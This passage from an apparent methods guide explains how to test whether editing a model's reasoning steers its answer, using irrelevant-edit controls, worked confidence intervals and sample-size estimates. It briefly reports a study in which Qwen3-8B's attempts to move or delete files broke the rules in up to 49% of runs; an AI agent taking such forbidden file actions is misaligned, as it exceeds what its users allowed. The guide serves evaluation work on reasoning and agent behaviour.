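5. Subtract the rate for the irrelevant edit from the rate for the real edit. The difference is the measured control that comes from what the edit says.

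The irrelevant edit is necessary because any interruption can make a model reconsider. Mouseli and Moayedi used a similar control, replacing the agent's reasoning with an equal number of dots. Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rules 49% of the time without reasoning, 47% with dots and 6% with its own reasoning, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning, not its length. For a single edited sentence, a normal sentence on the same subject is a better control than dots, because strange text can itself make the model reconsider. In the travel example, the control might be a remark about the weather in Edinburgh.

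Suppose the tester runs each version 50 times.

| Version | Runs that recommend the train | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original step | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| Real edit | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| Irrelevant edit | 33 of 50 | 66% |

The result is 8 percentage points higher with the edit than with the original, and 6 points higher with the irrelevant edit, so only 2 points could be due to the edit's content. The standard error of that difference is √(0.68 × 0.32 / 50 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 50), or about 9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −16 to +20 points, so the content may have helped, had no effect or made the result worse.

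An 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 350 runs per version: (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 353. A shift from 30% to 70% requires only about 20 runs per version, so a small test is enough to check whether an edit makes an obvious difference.

If the original version already gives the intended result in 95% of runs, an edit can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. The tester should then try an edit meant to produce a different answer.

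Even 350 runs per version test only one edit to one chain. To judge a kind of edit, such as a changed budget, the tester needs many chains from different requests. Runs from the same chain tend to resemble one another, so the tester should calculate the difference for each chain and treat the chains, not the runs, as the sample. For the same reason, Mouseli and Moayedi resampled whole episodes to calculate their confidence intervals.

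If the edit has no clear effect, the continuations may show why.

| What the continuations contain | Likely reason | What to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The deleted idea in new words | The model restated it | State the restriction in the request |
| An objection to the edit | The model tried to correct it | Check the edit, then add a reason for it |
| No further use of the edited point | Other steps support the same answer | Edit the plan or conclusion that depends on them |
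| Agreement with the edit but the same answer | Something outside the edited text may be driving the answer | Edit earlier or change the request |

A fourth version is worth adding, one that removes the original reasoning and puts the same change in the request. If this works as well as editing the reasoning, the user doesn't need access to the reasoning. This comparison is also possible with commercial models that show only a summary of their reasoning.
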